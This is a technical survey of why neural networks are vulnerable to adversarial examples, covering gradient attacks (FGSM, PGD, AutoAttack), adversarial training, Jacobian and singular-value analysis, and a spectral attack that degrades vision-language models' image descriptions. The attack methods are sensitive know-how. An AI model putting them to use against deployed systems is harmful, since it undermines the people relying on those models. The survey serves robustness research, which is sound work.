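# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: fixed linear maps, input-dependent maps, and the competing explanations

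## Adversarial examples and the linear algebra needed to discuss them

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would not notice, yet a machine-learning model that classified the original correctly now gives a wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per category. In the early 2000s, spammers began evading simple linear filters by adding innocuous words to their messages, and for some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear models such as neural networks would be harder to fool.

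Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep image classifiers are easy to fool with tiny changes to an image. Given an image x and a wrong label, they used optimization to search for the shortest perturbation r that makes the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. On MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) gave an error rate of 100%, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave between 2.2% and 2.6%. The 100% is largely by construction, because the search on each image aims at a wrong label. The results that need explaining are that such small perturbations are enough and that random noise of the same size has almost no effect.

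Part of the answer is simple. Noise with mean zero has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed direction, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. So whatever directions the network is sensitive to, noise mostly misses them, while an adversarial perturbation lines up with them. That leaves open where those directions come from. (Their own answer, that networks are too linear, comes up later.)

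### Budgets and norms

Write f(x) for the network's logits, the raw scores it gives to the classes, and suppose that the highest logit at x belongs to the correct class c. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ c.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this form and also requires x + δ to be a valid input, which for images means that every pixel value is between 0 and 1.

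The definition depends on how we measure the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Flipping one pixel from black to white makes both norms 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows only the second. On this scale, the 2013 perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of roughly 0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7.

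A budget can also be relative to the size of the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) uses the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖ instead of ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST this makes almost no difference, because the brightest pixel of a digit is about 1. For the ℓ2 norm, two papers that report the same ε can have budgets that differ tenfold. With ε = 0.02, a relative budget allows a perturbation of length 0.2 for an image of length 10 and 0.1 for an image of length 5, whereas an absolute budget allows 0.02 for both.

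The formula doesn't determine whether people can see a change of size ε. Researchers have to judge that separately, and they have often been lenient. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that people can still read the digits. Johnson and Rim think that conventional limits have now moved well past the point where the change is imperceptible.

### Attacks and adversarial training

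Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L, a number that measures how poorly the output matches the true label. Most attacks instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss, using the gradient ∇ₓL, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each pixel.

The version that takes the least compute is a single step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. In 2014, a step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, changed how GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, classified a photograph.

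Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step and returns to the allowed budget after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))),

where Π moves a point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. This was too optimistic about PGD as people actually ran it. Croce and Hein showed in 2020 that a fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss can both make PGD fail. If a network's logits are large enough, for example, the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls, though the network is no more robust than before.

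Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each input and counts the network as robust there only if all four fail. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size, the third is the gradient-based Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network, without using gradients. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found less robustness than the original papers had claimed, and for 13 models it lowered the figure by more than 10%. It was still a common benchmark in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, uses it. Johnson and Rim found that it reliably beat plain PGD attacks, including ones with thousands of iterations.

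Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, one looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y),

so that each update of the weights first searches for a bad perturbation of the current inputs and then trains on the result. The search is what helps, and added noise is no substitute. In the 2014 experiments on MNIST, training on gradient-sign examples cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise. Later work found that networks trained against the single step can remain open to stronger attacks, which is why Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD. Croce and Hein counted adversarial training in 2020 among the few defences that nobody had broken, and for Johnson and Rim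 in 2026 it is still the standard of comparison. It is also expensive: a search of K gradient steps makes training roughly K times as costly.

### A ReLU network as a product of matrices

A ReLU network alternates two operations. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, and then the network applies the function max(0, z) to each entry z of the result. Each entry is a hidden unit, which is on if z is positive and off otherwise.

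For one given input, applying max(0, z) to a vector does the same thing as multiplying it by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. With three layers, and leaving out the biases,

f(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁ x.

The weight matrices are the same for every input, but the diagonal matrices depend on the input x. Their diagonal entries, each either one or zero, form the activation pattern of x.

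*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, one output and no biases. W₁ has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). W₂ has rows (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). W₃ is the single row (1, −1, 1).

For the input (1, 2), the first layer gives (1, 2, −2), which becomes (1, 2, 0) when the negative entry is set to zero. The second layer also gives (1, 2, 0), so the pattern is 110 in both layers and the output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. Multiplying out the matrices with this pattern gives the row (−1, 0), so near this point the network computes minus the first coordinate. For the input (2, 1), the first layer has the same pattern and gives (2, 1, 0), but the second gives (−1, 1, 0), so its first unit switches off. The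 output is still −1, but the matrix is now (0, −1), so near this point the network computes minus the second coordinate. A change in the state of one unit out of six has turned the direction in which the network is sensitive by a right angle.

A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern, and the network is a single affine map on that set. Other definitions are also in use. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent ones, and their small network has three to seven regions depending on the choice. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that regions defined by activation pattern are convex. If an image and its adversarial example have the same pattern, so does every point on the straight line between them. Definitions based only on the function the network computes can merge neighbouring regions and lose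 this property, though the two approaches give similar counts for typical weights.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs, taken at x. Inside a linear region it is simply the product above,

J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁,

and biases shift the output without changing it. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, state how far one can trust it: f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ holds exactly as long as x + δ stays in the region of x, and beyond that it is an approximation. On the boundary between two regions the Jacobian may not exist, as on the line between the two points above.

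### Singular values, operator norms and the Lipschitz constant

Once the network near x is represented by a matrix, its sensitivity there depends on how much that matrix stretches different vectors. For example, the matrix A with rows (6, 8) and (−0.8, 0.6) sends the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the perpendicular unit vector (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1). The first vector grows tenfold, the second keeps its length, and the two outputs are still perpendicular.

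Every matrix A can be described this way by its singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1 (here the two vectors just named), and the columns of U are the matching output directions. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the stretching factors, called singular values, which here are 10 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by 1 if it is along the first input direction and by 0.1 if it is along the second.

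When the input has many dimensions, this explains much of the contrast with random noise. Suppose a matrix acts on 784 inputs and has one singular value of 10 and 783 of 1. It stretches its worst direction tenfold, but it stretches a random vector by a factor of only about 1.06 (the root mean square, √(883/784)), because a random vector has very little of its length in any one direction. Real Jacobians need not have singular values like these, but the example shows that a map can greatly amplify an adversarial perturbation while barely amplifying random noise.

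The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If the ℓ2 norm measures both inputs and outputs, the operator norm equals the largest singular value, which is 10 for A. With the ℓ∞ norm for both, it is 14, attained at (1, 1), which A sends to (14, −0.2). The most damaging direction therefore depends on the norm that limits the perturbation, and singular vectors describe it exactly only for ℓ2. For a classifier, the direction that moves the logits furthest also may not change the predicted class, because raising all the logits equally leaves their ranking the same.

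The Lipschitz constant extends the operator norm from a matrix to a whole function. It is the smallest K for which ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ K‖x − z‖ for every pair of inputs x and z. A local Lipschitz constant requires this only for pairs in some neighbourhood. For a ReLU network, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that the constant equals the largest operator norm of a generalised Jacobian, which also covers the boundary points. According to *LipBaB* (2021), the computation can ignore those points. The network of Stargalla and colleagues has only the Jacobians (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1.

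A small Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples near the input. If the correct logit leads every other by at least m, and K is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the logits, then no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) can change the predicted class (the √2 appears because the lead is a difference of two logits). A large constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist, since the network may be steep only far from real images. The product of the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on K that can be computed without any inputs.

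All the Jacobians of a network contain the same weight matrices and differ only in their zeros and ones. If the weights dominate, the sensitive directions are nearly the same for every input, and one could find them once, from the weights, and shrink them. If the zeros and ones matter enough, each input has sensitive directions of its own. This happens in the small example, where the product of the weight matrices alone, (−1, 0), gives exactly the right direction at (1, 2) but is perpendicular to the right direction at (2, 1). Either could be true of a trained classifier with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues examined the weights, layer by layer, while Johnson and Rim work from the hypothesis that the instability can lie in the part of the map that varies with the input.

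## What the weight matrices alone predict, and where they fail

Two common methods estimate a network's sensitivity from its weights alone. One multiplies the operator norms of the layers, which gives the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant mentioned above. The other deletes the ReLUs, multiplies the weight matrices into a single fixed map, and uses its singular vectors to find the sensitive directions. The norm product never underestimates the network's sensitivity, but it is usually too high. The fixed map can overestimate or underestimate sensitivity, and it can be zero for a very sensitive network.

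### Multiplying the layers' norms

The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones cannot lengthen a vector. For the Jacobian of a three-layer ReLU network, this gives

‖W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the limit is the same at every input. Roth and colleagues trace this conservative measure of sensitivity to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

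The ℓ2 norm of a layer is the largest singular value σ of its weight matrix W, and estimating it takes little computation. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ, and rescaling it to length 1 each time, turns it towards the leading singular direction, so the factor by which W stretches it approaches σ. In 2017 Yoshida and Miyato penalized this norm during training by adding (λ/2)·Σσ² to the loss, summed over the layers. The gradient of the penalty for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where u and v are the leading output and input directions, so the penalty shrinks the layer only along its leading direction. Roth and colleagues explain that one round of multiplication per update is usually enough because the weights change little between updates.

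Other methods, such as Parseval networks, spectral normalization and orthogonal convolutions, replace the penalty with a hard constraint on the norm or orthogonality of each weight matrix. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, surveys such constraints and methods for estimating the Lipschitz constant. If every layer has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, so does every Jacobian of the network. The formula from the previous section then guarantees a radius of m/√2 wherever the correct logit leads by m. Johnson and Rim object that limiting every layer constrains the network more than robustness requires, and that the excess constraint reduces the range of functions the network can represent.

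### Why the product is too high

In a two-layer network, W₁ stretches its leading input direction by its largest singular value and sends it to a direction u₁ in the hidden layer. W₂ stretches a vector by its largest singular value only if the vector lies along its leading input direction, v₂. The two layers together therefore reach the full product of their norms only if u₁ passes through the ReLUs unshortened and then points along v₂. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which each layer has one large singular value, the rest are close to zero, and u₁ is perpendicular to v₂. The second layer then removes almost all of the perturbation that the first one amplified.

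Suppose both large singular values are 10, so the norm product is 100. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05. If u₁ and v₂ had that cosine, the two layers together would stretch a vector by a factor of only about 5, even without any ReLUs. This probably exaggerates the loss, because the layers of a trained network aren't random relative to each other. But the stretch would equal the norm product only if every layer were perfectly aligned with the next, which Johnson and Rim note does not generically occur.

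Even the exact Lipschitz constant can reflect how the network behaves far from any real image. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. They therefore expect a penalty on the norm product to act mostly where there is no data.

In the small network of Stargalla and colleagues from the previous section, the three layers have ℓ2 norms of √2, about 1.93 and √3. Their product is about 4.73, while the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. For large networks, the true constant is impractical to compute exactly, because the problem is NP-hard even for very simple architectures. Johnson and Rim cite Virmaux and Scaman (2018) and Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) for measurements of how far the product exceeds better estimates.

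Barsbey and colleagues tighten the product with a correction factor of at most 1 for each pair of successive layers. The factor measures how well the dominant output directions of one layer feed into the dominant input directions of the next, for the worst pattern of zeros and ones between them. A layer with h units has 2ʰ such patterns, so they use a greedy search by Scaman and Virmaux, who report that it comes within about 1% of the exact answer when that can be computed.

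They tested the resulting bound on a simplified MNIST task (digits 0–4 against 5–9), using networks with two hidden layers of 300 units. The networks differed in the rank of their hidden weight matrices. Across them, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured rise in loss under attack, but it was about ten times as large. The factor of ten doesn't measure the gap between the norm product and the Lipschitz constant, because their bound also includes the alignment correction, which lowers it, and replaces each layer's norm with a larger expression that is easier to interpret, which raises it. The correlation is the more informative result, because a bound that is far too high can still rank networks correctly, at least when they share an architecture and a task and differ in one setting.

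### A network for which the fixed map is zero

Let h(t) = ReLU(10t) − ReLU(10t − 1). This function is 0 for negative t, rises with slope 10 until t = 0.1, and stays at 1 after that. The function f(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) + h(x₂) is then a ReLU network with four hidden units. The rows of W₁ are (10, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 10), the biases are 0, −1, 0 and −1, and W₂ is the row (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Input | Activation pattern | f | True gradient |
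| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.05, 0.5) | 1011 | 1.5 | (10, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.05) | 1110 | 1.5 | (0, 10) |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 1010 | 1 | (10, 10) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1111 | 2 | (0, 0) |

The product W₂W₁ is (10 − 10, 10 − 10) = (0, 0). If we delete the ReLUs, the network becomes the constant function 2, and no perturbation changes its output. The full network also outputs 2 near (0.5, 0.5), because all four units are on there and the two units of each pair cancel. At the other three inputs, at least one pair has one unit on and the other off, so its units don't cancel, and the network is sensitive to perturbations that have no effect on the fixed map.

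If we replace both 10s in h with 1000, the nonzero gradients become a hundred times as large, but W₂W₁ is still zero. So the norm of the fixed map puts no upper limit on the network's sensitivity. The norm can also be larger than the sensitivity. For example, ReLU(10t) − ReLU(−10t) equals 10t, but removing the ReLUs gives 20t. In general, the product of the weight matrices is the Jacobian at an input that turns on every unit, and some networks have no such input.

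The norm product does better here because it is at least a valid upper bound. W₁ has an ℓ2 norm of √200 ≈ 14.1 and W₂ has a norm of 2, so the product is about 28.3. The true Lipschitz constant is 14.1, the length of the gradient at (0.05, 0.05). At that point, W₁ stretches the unit vector along (1, 1) to length 14.1, with four equal entries. The ReLUs set two of them to zero, which leaves a length of 10. W₂ could stretch a vector of that length to 20, but this one is 45° from W₂'s leading input direction, so the output changes by only 14.1. The ReLUs and the misalignment each reduce the change by a factor of √2, which is why the product is twice the true constant.

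The singular vectors that go with these norms also don't show which input direction matters. Both singular values of W₁ are 14.1, so the first layer stretches every vector in the plane equally, and any two perpendicular vectors can serve as its singular vectors. The leading input direction of W₂ is in the hidden layer, and mapping it back to the inputs with W₁ᵀ gives zero. Yet only the first coordinate matters at (0.05, 0.5), and only the second at (0.5, 0.05). To know which coordinate matters at a given input, we need the activation pattern as well as the weights.

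### A guarantee is not an explanation

Suppose a classifier answers "A" where f is above 1.25 and "B" elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.5), f exceeds the threshold by 0.75, so the norm product guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.75/28.3 ≈ 0.027 changes the answer, but the nearest point with a different answer is 0.475 away. At (0.05, 0.5), f exceeds the threshold by 0.25, so the guarantee is 0.0088, and the nearest point with a different answer is 0.025 away, reached by decreasing the first coordinate. (The √2 from the two-logit formula doesn't appear because there is only one score.)

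Both guarantees are correct, and they are enough for an engineer who only needs safety within 0.005. But they explain little about why the second input is so much easier to attack. The radii differ only because f has different values at the two points. The calculation uses a sensitivity of 28.3 at both, although the first is in the middle of a plateau and the second is on a slope. That number also gives no information about which coordinate to change.

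### Networks with a few dominant singular values

The singular values of single layers can still matter in practice. In the example, no direction stands out in W₁ because its singular values are equal. Barsbey and colleagues studied the opposite case, where a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Engineers like such matrices because they are compressible, meaning that one can drop the small singular values and store the others in less memory.

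The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the overall size of a matrix's weights. Suppose a matrix with 400 singular values has a Frobenius norm of 20. If the singular values are all equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 10, and the matrix can amplify a perturbation ten times as much. The paper's main theorem gives an upper limit on a layer's norm in terms of its compressibility, but a higher upper limit doesn't prove a higher norm. A second result, in the appendix, shows that if k singular values account for nearly all of the Frobenius norm, the largest is at least about the Frobenius norm divided by √k.

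To test whether attacks make use of this, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, adding a penalty on the sum of the first layer's singular values. The penalty favours matrices with few large singular values, but it would also shrink the weights, so they rescaled the matrix to the same Frobenius norm after every update. As they raised the penalty, accuracy under attack fell steeply. The perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the hidden representation further relative to its length.

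A similar comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows the change in direction more directly. Barsbey and colleagues trained a compressible network with the penalty and an ordinary one without it. They computed attacks on 100 images for each network and measured how closely each perturbation aligned with the first 20 singular directions of the first layer. The attacks on the ordinary network were spread over all 20 directions, while those on the compressible network were concentrated on a few.

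Rows can dominate a matrix as well as singular values. A row of W holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, so a few dominant rows raise it. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers, ViT and Swin, with a penalty that encourages such rows, and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. ViT learned CIFAR-10, and Swin learned SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The accuracies in percent were:

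| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin results are easier to interpret, since accuracy on unperturbed images barely changes while accuracy under attack falls by 30 points. ViT also becomes less accurate on unperturbed images, which accounts for part of its decline under attack. Small penalties make little difference to either model.

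This evidence is causal, because the experimenters deliberately changed the structure of the weights and robustness fell. It fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and also under adversarial training. The dominant directions may not account for the whole effect, since a penalty strong enough to reshape the weights may also change which features the network learns. But when Barsbey and colleagues kept the networks compressible and penalized the alignment between successive layers, robustness improved, which makes it more plausible that perturbations pass from one layer's dominant directions to the next. They also found that dominant rows, unlike larger weights in general, made networks more vulnerable to a single perturbation applied to many inputs.

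The experiments don't establish that ordinary networks are fragile for this reason. Even without the penalty, the attack cuts ViT's accuracy from 92.0% to 38.3% and Swin's from 88.9% to 38.4%. Concentrating the weights makes an existing weakness worse, but most of the drop in accuracy occurs without the penalty.

### The weakest directions in vision-language models

Most research on the singular values of weights has been about the largest ones, but *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) examines the smallest. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. Each of its weight matrices acts on a representation of the image and the prompt, and nearly erases whatever part of that representation lies along the matrix's weakest singular directions. An attacker could therefore try to push the representation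 into those directions, so that the content of the image is lost before the model produces its answer.

Their attack, SSGRA, adjusts the pixels to increase the share of the representation that lies in the weakest directions of a selected set of matrices. It can also make the representation as different as possible from that of the clean image. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters), LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), asking "What is shown in the image?" for each of 100 photographs, with ℓ∞ perturbation limits between 0.002 and 0.005. They rated an attack as stronger when the new answer was less similar to the model's answer for the clean image, using BERTScore to measure similarity of meaning and ROUGE-L to measure shared wording. This criterion is looser than a wrong label, since a changed description can still be correct.

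Compared with the strongest of six existing attacks, SSGRA lowered the meaning score on Qwen by a further 8% to 20% and the wording score by a further 31% to 98%, depending on the budget. The further reductions were at most 7% for meaning and 19% for wording on LLaVA, and at most 0.8% and 3% on Gemma. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the experimenters chose which matrices to target by testing them on a small validation set.

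Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues connect the differences between the models to the proportion of matrices with a singular value near zero. Outside the attention layers, the smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 24.9% of Qwen's matrices, 27.7% of LLaVA's and 12.2% of Gemma's. LLaVA therefore has the highest proportion, although the researchers say that Qwen, the most affected model, does. Gemma also has the lowest proportion of matrices with a singular value above 10, at 11.3% compared with 18.8% for Qwen and 19.4% for LLaVA. Large singular values would therefore account for the three results equally well, and a correlation across three models can't distinguish between the two explanations.

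The better evidence is an experiment on Qwen in which the attack pushed representations towards either the weakest or the strongest singular directions. Pushing towards the weakest produced a strong attack, while pushing towards the strongest did only minor damage. The tuned attack on this model used only the spectral objective, so steering representations into the weak directions is enough to ruin the answers. This doesn't show that the weak directions make the model vulnerable to other attacks. Testing that would require changing the small singular values and attacking again, but the weights of all three models were left unchanged.

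An attack with no spectral objective also moved the representations towards the ten weakest directions in some of the feed-forward layers, though not in the attention layers. This is weak evidence that other attacks have the same effect, and it doesn't show whether the movement caused the damage.

This effect can occur in the same network as the one in the compressibility results, where perturbations favoured the strongest directions. The two results appear contradictory because the studies measured different things. Barsbey and colleagues measured the perturbation itself, which does most harm if the first layer amplifies it. The vision-language study measured the whole representation of the attacked image. Most of that representation is content the model needs but can't use if the next matrix shrinks it to nearly nothing.

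In the vision-language models, the singular vectors are directions inside the network, so they don't tell an attacker which pixels to change. To find those pixels, SSGRA takes up to 1,000 gradient steps through the model for each image.

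## How the local linear map changes with the input, and how attacks find its sensitive directions

An attacker needs the singular vectors of the Jacobian J(x) to know which pixels of an image x to change. J(x) depends on both the weights and the activation pattern at x. A different image usually has a different activation pattern and different sensitive directions, as in the two-input network of the previous section, so the attacker has to find the singular vectors again for each image.

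### Few directions matter at any one input

Let v₁, v₂, … be the input singular vectors of J(x), with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. A small perturbation δ then moves the logits by a vector whose squared length is

‖J(x)δ‖² = σ₁²⟨δ, v₁⟩² + σ₂²⟨δ, v₂⟩² + …,

where ⟨δ, vᵢ⟩ is the component of δ along vᵢ. For a fixed ℓ2 length, the sum is largest when δ points along v₁.

Most directions add nothing to this sum. The Jacobian has one row per class, so its rank is at most the number of classes, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) points out. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, so at most 10 singular values are nonzero. On average, a random perturbation has only 10/3,072 of its squared length in the corresponding 10 directions, so it changes the logits no more than a perturbation about 6% as long that lies entirely within them. *JIVE* (2026), a paper on making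 the output of image generators more varied, uses the same formula to explain why random perturbations in those models barely change the final image.

The limit of 10 applies to each image separately. It doesn't imply that two images share their 10 directions.

### The power method

The previous section described how to estimate a layer's norm by multiplying a vector repeatedly by W and Wᵀ. The same method finds v₁ if we replace W with J(x). Starting from a random direction v, each round has four steps:

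1. Multiply v by J(x). The result is the change in the logits that a small perturbation along v would cause.
2. Divide the result by its length, which gives a logit direction u.
3. Multiply u by J(x)ᵀ. The result is the input direction that moves the logits fastest along u.
4. Divide by the length again, which gives the new v.

Each round multiplies the component of v along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling, so after enough rounds v is close to v₁ and the length of J(x)v is close to σ₁. Suppose the only nonzero singular values are 10 and 8, and v starts with equal components along v₁ and v₂. The ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of 100/64 ≈ 1.56 per round. The cosine between v and v₁ is 0.84 after one round and 0.99 after five.

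Step 3 is ordinary backpropagation, which also computes the gradient of the loss, and standard software can compute step 1 in a similar way, so the procedure doesn't require writing out the Jacobian. The computation adds up because every image requires repeated rounds. Roth and colleagues note that penalizing σ₁ of the Jacobian during training takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD.

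For other norms, only the rescaling changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, step 4 keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel changes by the same amount.

### PGD as a power method

Roth and colleagues' main result is that PGD can carry out exactly these rounds. Suppose the attack maximizes ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, the distance the logits move, and both norms are ℓ2. Running the network on x + δ and subtracting f(x) gives J(x)δ, as long as x + δ is still in the linear region of x. The gradient of the distance with respect to the logits is this vector divided by its length, which is the u of step 2. Backpropagation then multiplies u by J(x)ᵀ. PGD adds a multiple of the result to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. If the step is very large, the old δ no longer matters, and the projection rescales the new direction to length ε.

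Adversarial training with this attack adds a multiple λ of the largest logit change to the loss. Inside one linear region, the largest change is ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian, so training minimizes the average of

L(x, y) + λε‖J(x)‖.

This is an input-dependent operator norm penalty. It penalizes the network's sensitivity only at the training images, whereas a penalty on the layers' norms does not depend on the input.

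The proof allows ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ for the perturbation and for the logits. It requires that

- the attack's loss is a norm of the change in the logits,
- the step size goes to infinity, and
- every point within the budget is in the same linear region as x.

The assumption about step size seems harmless in practice. When Roth and colleagues increased it during adversarial training, robustness rose at first, then levelled off and stayed level even at very large step sizes. The assumption of a single linear region is stronger, because perturbations of ordinary size reach well beyond one region. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant across the allowed perturbations.

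PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, which doesn't meet the condition on the loss. With cross-entropy, u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and two others 0.2 and 0.1, then u is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). This vector depends on the network's confidence, not on which logit direction the Jacobian stretches most, so further steps within one region need not turn the perturbation towards v₁.

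The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the iteration finds the largest change. For some pairs of norms, such as ℓ∞ for the perturbation and ℓ2 for the logits, computing the operator norm is NP-hard. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example where the iteration fails when the input is limited in ℓ2 norm and the output is measured by the size of its largest entry. The matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so its norm is 2. If the second coordinate of the random start is more than twice the size of the first, the iteration keeps only the second output, moves to (0, 1) or (0, −1), and stays there with an estimate of 1. For a Gaussian start, this happens about 29.5% of the time. When both the input and the output are measured in ℓ2, the method fails only if the start is exactly perpendicular to the leading direction.

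### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues attacked a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The theorem doesn't cover this attack, so it was an open question whether its perturbations would align with the singular vectors. The budgets were 1.75 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, the smallest at which nearly every attack on the ordinary network succeeded.

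The power method gives only the leading singular vector. To get all the singular vectors, they held the activation pattern fixed, ran randomly perturbed copies of an image through the network, and fitted a matrix to the results by linear regression. They did this for 200 test images and their adversarial examples, using the last hidden layer as the output instead of the logits.

The adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors and progressively less with the later ones. The singular vectors of a random network showed no such pattern. Larger perturbations aligned less well with v₁, as one would expect if the Jacobian changes on the way. (The paper plots these cosines but doesn't state their values.)

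Adversarial training and a direct penalty on σ₁ both made the Jacobian's singular values much smaller. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layer norms had almost no effect on the singular values, which fits the earlier argument that this penalty acts mostly in parts of the input space where there is no data.

To compare robustness fairly, the penalties were tuned so that all the robust training methods had roughly the same accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy was 93.5% for the ordinary network, 83.6% with ℓ2 adversarial training, 84.6% with the Jacobian penalty and 81.5% with the layer penalty. Under attack, the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training performed about equally well over the whole range of attack budgets, while the layer penalty helped little. The Jacobian penalty and adversarial training also matched on a larger network, WRN-28-10, with clean accuracies of 91.3% and 91.8%,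 and results on SVHN were similar.

This match may be partly due to how they computed the penalty. They describe one version that uses σ₁ and another that measures how far the logits move when the input is shifted a finite distance along v₁, and they found the second slightly more stable. The settings they list include a distance of 1.75, the same as the attack budget, so the penalty probably measured the network's behaviour as far from the image as the attack could reach. That would make it closer to adversarial training than the formula suggests. The experiments also date from 2019 and didn't use AutoAttack, so the absolute robustness figures may be too high.

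They then tested how far the linear approximation extends by comparing the network's response to a perturbation with the response J(x) predicts. In the adversarially trained network, the two responses stayed close up to the full perturbation budget used in training, even in adversarial directions. The ordinary network departed much more from the prediction, and the largest singular value of its J(x) was high around the image. Adversarial training also made units less likely to switch state when noise was added to a test image, but not when it was added to random points in the input space.

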